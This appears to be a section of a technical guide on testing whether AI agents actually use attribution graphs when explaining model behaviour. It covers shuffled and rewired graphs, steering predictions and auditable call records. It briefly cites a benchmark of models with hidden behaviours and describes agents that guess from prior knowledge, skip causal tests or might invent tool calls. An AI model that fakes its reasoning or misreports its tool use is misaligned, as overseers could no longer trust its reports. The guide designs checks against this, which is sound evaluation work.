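Models can often guess the cause of even a strange behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models only descriptions of four behaviours whose causes other researchers had found with an interpretability tool. For each behaviour, both models named the published cause within three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts.

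### Control conditions

Five controls help to separate what a reader gets from the graph from what it already knows:

| What the reader receives | What the control isolates | Sign of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and output, but no graph | What general knowledge is enough for | The answer is as good as with the graph |
| The graph with labels shuffled among nodes | Whether the reader connects labels with edges | The expected story stays the same |
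| The graph with edges shuffled | Whether the reader uses the edges | The reader describes edges that are no longer there |
| The graph with codes instead of labels | Whether the reader can follow the structure alone | The reader calls a coded node "Texas" |
| Graphs for wrong answers or unexpected routes | Whether the reader can report something it would not expect | The reader gives the textbook route |

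Every test should include the version without a graph, which takes the least compute. Patel and colleagues' method found the middle step for 97 of 100 prompts, but a model given only the prompts could probably name nearly all of the states and countries too.

Replacing labels with codes works only if nothing else reveals the labels. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's output with the help of explanations. When the class names were visible, the models scored above 70 percent on several datasets without any explanation. When the researchers replaced the names with codes such as Class_1, the highest-scoring explanation was one that only revealed which class each code stood for. In an attribution graph, a node's promoted tokens or example passages can also reveal its label, so a script has to hide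 those too.

Poché and colleagues also recommend including extra cases in which the target model is wrong, since a reader can't explain those by solving the task. The Savannah question from *ADAG* is one such case. A stricter option is to train the target model on invented facts, as Li and colleagues did, so that the reader cannot know the middle step. However, the existing transcoders may reproduce the retrained model less accurately, which would add to the error nodes.

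### A rewired Dallas graph

The small grouped graph from earlier has an edge of +6 from "Texas" to "say Austin" and one of +1 from "Dallas" to the output. A script can swap the sources of these two edges and leave everything else alone:

```
Original              Rewired
B -> E +6             A -> E +6
A -> F +1             B -> F +1

A Dallas | B Texas | E say Austin | F output Austin
```

Every node in the rewired graph keeps the same total input and the same number of outgoing edges, so the header can stay the same. The right answer changes, though, because Dallas now mainly promotes "say Austin" directly, while Texas adds only 1 to the output.

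An agent that still reports "Dallas activates Texas, which activates 'say Austin'" is guessing, because the second edge no longer exists. A numerical question makes the difference easier to score. In the original graph, about 70 percent of Dallas's influence on the answer runs through Texas. In the rewired graph, the path through Texas has a strength of 8/10 × 1/15 = 0.05 and the path around it has a strength of 6/14 × 7/15 = 0.20, so the share through Texas falls to about 21 percent.

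The question has to be about the graph in the prompt, not the target model. Otherwise, a careful reader might notice that the rewired graph looks implausible and reasonably give the usual explanation. If the reader uses expansion calls, they all have to return the rewired data, and `steer` has to be unavailable.

Adding noise is a gentler version of this control. Haklay and colleagues mixed their agent's experimental results with a randomly permuted copy:

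(1 − α) × original + α × permuted

On the "Mary and John" task, accuracy hardly changed at low values of α but fell sharply above 0.7, so the agent must have used the results to some extent. It is less clear why moderate noise did little harm. The agent could have relied on memory or still recognised the pattern. Rewiring avoids this ambiguity because it replaces the right answer with a different one.

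### Predicting the effect of steering

The controls test whether the reader uses the graph, but not whether the reader's explanation is true of the target model. To test the explanation, the reader can predict from the serialized graph how suppressing a supernode will affect the target model's output. A script can then suppress the supernode and compare the output with the prediction.

Suppose the script sets "Texas" to zero in the original graph. The total input to "say Austin" falls from 8 to 2 (counting 1 from omitted features), so its contribution to the output should fall from 7 to 1.75. The logit of "Austin" should drop by 5.25, or by the full 7 if an input of 2 is too weak to activate "say Austin". The same calculation for "say a capital" gives a drop of about 2.9. In the rewired graph, suppressing "Texas" would lower the logit by only 1.

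A reader could predict without the graph that "Austin" will become less likely, so it is more useful to ask for the size of the drop, the order of several supernodes, or the answer that will replace "Austin". The script can then compare predictions made from the real graph, from the rewired graph and without a graph. If the reader uses the graph and the graph is accurate, the predictions from the real graph should be closest to the measured effects.

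The questions also need a balance of large and small effects. In *ADAG*'s Dallas example, 22 of the 25 groups barely changed the answer, so a reader that always predicted "no change" would be right 88 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false claims in a similar test with edited prompts. A claim was true if the edit changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points.

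A correct prediction also has to be specific to the supernode, because Birardi and Paulo found that suppressing random features often removes an answer too. The script should therefore also suppress random groups with the same number of features, from the same layers and with similar activations. If the chosen supernode were no different from 20 such groups, it would have a larger effect than all of them only 1 time in 21, or about 5 percent of the time.

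Three details of the procedure can change the result:

- The reader has to commit to its prediction before anyone runs the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues gave their agents no way to intervene for the same reason.
- Suppression can understate a feature's role if other features do the same job, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out. Amplifying the feature avoids this problem but can push the model into an unnatural state, so it makes sense to test both.
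- The comparison run should go through the same steps without changing a feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses such a baseline so that errors in reconstructing the activations don't count as effects of the feature.

### Why a prediction can fail

A reader can reason correctly from the graph and still make a wrong prediction if pruning removed a relevant feature. In the pruning example, a node threshold of 0.7 removed the Dallas feature and its input of +1 to "Austin". A reader of that graph would predict that suppressing the Texas feature leaves only the opposing input of −3, but the correct total is −2. At a threshold of 0.8, the graph keeps the Dallas feature, and the same reasoning gives the correct total.

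A designer can find the cause by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Likely cause if the prediction is now right |
|---|---|
| A script calculates the effect from the same text | The reader made a mistake |
| The text lists single features instead of supernodes | The grouping hid a difference between features |
| The text has a higher node threshold | Pruning removed something important |
| The steered run keeps the original attention patterns | The suppression changed where the model attends |

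The script's calculation should be run first and repeated after every change to the text. Otherwise, extra features might seem unhelpful only because the reader couldn't follow the longer graph.

If the complete graph also gives the wrong prediction and fixing the attention patterns doesn't help, the remaining possible cause is the replacement model. Its transcoders may have missed part of the computation. Suppressing one feature can also activate others that were inactive on the original prompt and so never appeared in the graph.

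Hanna and colleagues' library offers three steering methods: iterative, constrained and direct-effects patching. These can give different results for the same supernode, so a designer should use the same one throughout a test.

### Do interpretability tools help agents predict behaviour?

Karvonen and colleagues ran the closest large test, though without attribution graphs. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. It could use one of three tools that read the target model's activations, or none. In one case, Gemma-3 27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters.

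None of the tools helped the agent judge claims about Gemma-3 27B. Across 1,294 claims, they changed its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranked true claims above false ones, by between −0.012 and +0.004. The tools changed individual predictions, but improvements and mistakes cancelled out. One tool described activations in words, but the relevant cause appeared explicitly in its output for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

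Attribution graphs might do better because their edges represent causal effects. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that circuit-level access may be necessary, but nobody has run this test with attribution graphs.

An agent can give a poor answer even when the graph contains the information it needs. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests agents on models with hidden behaviours, describes agents that ignored a useful tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other agents relied so heavily on one tool's output that they missed behaviours they would normally have found. Whether the agent opened the relevant nodes is therefore worth checking in the log before attributing a poor result to the graph.

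### Agreement with human explanations

Many evaluations compare an agent's explanation with a published one. This rewards recall and assumes that the published explanation is right. Earlier researchers had described one component of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most strongly to that token only 42 percent of the time on 150 ordinary texts. In the task about objects in boxes, a published group of 40 components was supposed to find the right object, but only 12 of them attended most strongly to it in more than half of 500 examples. An agent that described these components accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the published explanations.

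Agreement with the final answer also doesn't show how the agent got there. Haklay and colleagues' agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component but did no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

Khan and colleagues avoid both problems by using small circuits built from known programs, so the function of each circuit is known. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervening. With the best model for each measure, it assigned 79 percent of components to the right category and described 83 percent of the tasks correctly. Its detailed descriptions were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

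On 31 of the tasks, Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same underlying model, described the tasks as accurately as HyVE (76.7 percent). Its final answers alone would not have shown that it ran a causal test in only 15 cases and that, in four others, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the target model.

The agents were worse at testing explanations than at proposing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52 percent of its code ran without an error. On a circuit for addition in Llama-3 8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 7 of 10 components wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for the cause of the answer. A reader of an attribution graph could make the same mistake with a feature that has a relevant label but little influence.

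### Testing competing explanations

An agent is less likely to settle for the first plausible explanation if it has to compare several. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, ICML 2026) describes a system that compares explanations of single features. For each explanation, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the target model, scores the explanation on seven measures and revises it to address its weakest scores. If two explanations do equally well, it reports both.

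One feature was originally labeled as being about understanding technology, but the tests showed that it responded to informal French in texts on that subject.

The overall results are less convincing than they look. A revised explanation ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original had up to four revisions, and with four, a revision would rank first about 80 percent of the time if all five explanations were equally good. The agent also used the same measures to improve the explanations and to rank them. A fairer test would compare the original with one final revision on new prompts.

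Prompts are still useful for checking a graph's labels. To test the "Texas" supernode, a reader could write 12 prompts about places in Texas, such as Houston and San Antonio, and 12 matching prompts about places in other states. If the supernode's features respond equally to both sets, "US places" would be a better label.

### A record that others can check

Someone who wants to verify an answer needs to know which parts of the graph the reader saw. Here is a record for the five expansion calls from the previous section, with the same illustrative weights:

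```
target: gemma-2-2b | source set: gemmascope-transcoder-16k
node threshold 0.8 | edge threshold 0.98
calls: inputs(F,2) inputs(E,2) inputs(B,2) paths(A,F,2) examples(B)
supernode influence: listed 77% | opened 41%
claim 1: the main route runs through Texas
  edges: A->B +8, B->E +6, E->F +7
claim 2: a shortcut bypasses Texas
  edges: A->F +1
prediction: suppressing B lowers the "Austin" logit by 5.25
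```

The percentages count only supernodes and assume that "capital" is the only input to "say a capital". The record separates nodes that appeared in a reply from those whose inputs the reader opened. It should also link to the saved graph and the table of feature ids. After the steering experiment, a script can add the measured effect, the patching method and the results for random groups.

A program can use the record to catch some guesses. None of the five replies included C, the "capital" supernode, so if the reader claims that "capital" activates "say a capital", it must have taken this from general knowledge or from the published circuit. Because the claim is correct, only the record can show that it didn't come from the replies.

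The program that runs the tools should write the list of calls, because the agent could forget or invent some. The program should also check each call's arguments before running it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that records can't be trusted if tools accept unchecked input. In a scan of six open-source agent projects, 64 percent of the security findings involved such tools.

A reader can decide on an answer first and then look for matching edges, so a correct citation doesn't prove that the reader relied on the cited edges. To test this, a script can delete those edges and ask a fresh copy of the reader the same question. If the new answer still describes the deleted route, the reader probably didn't need the graph to produce it.
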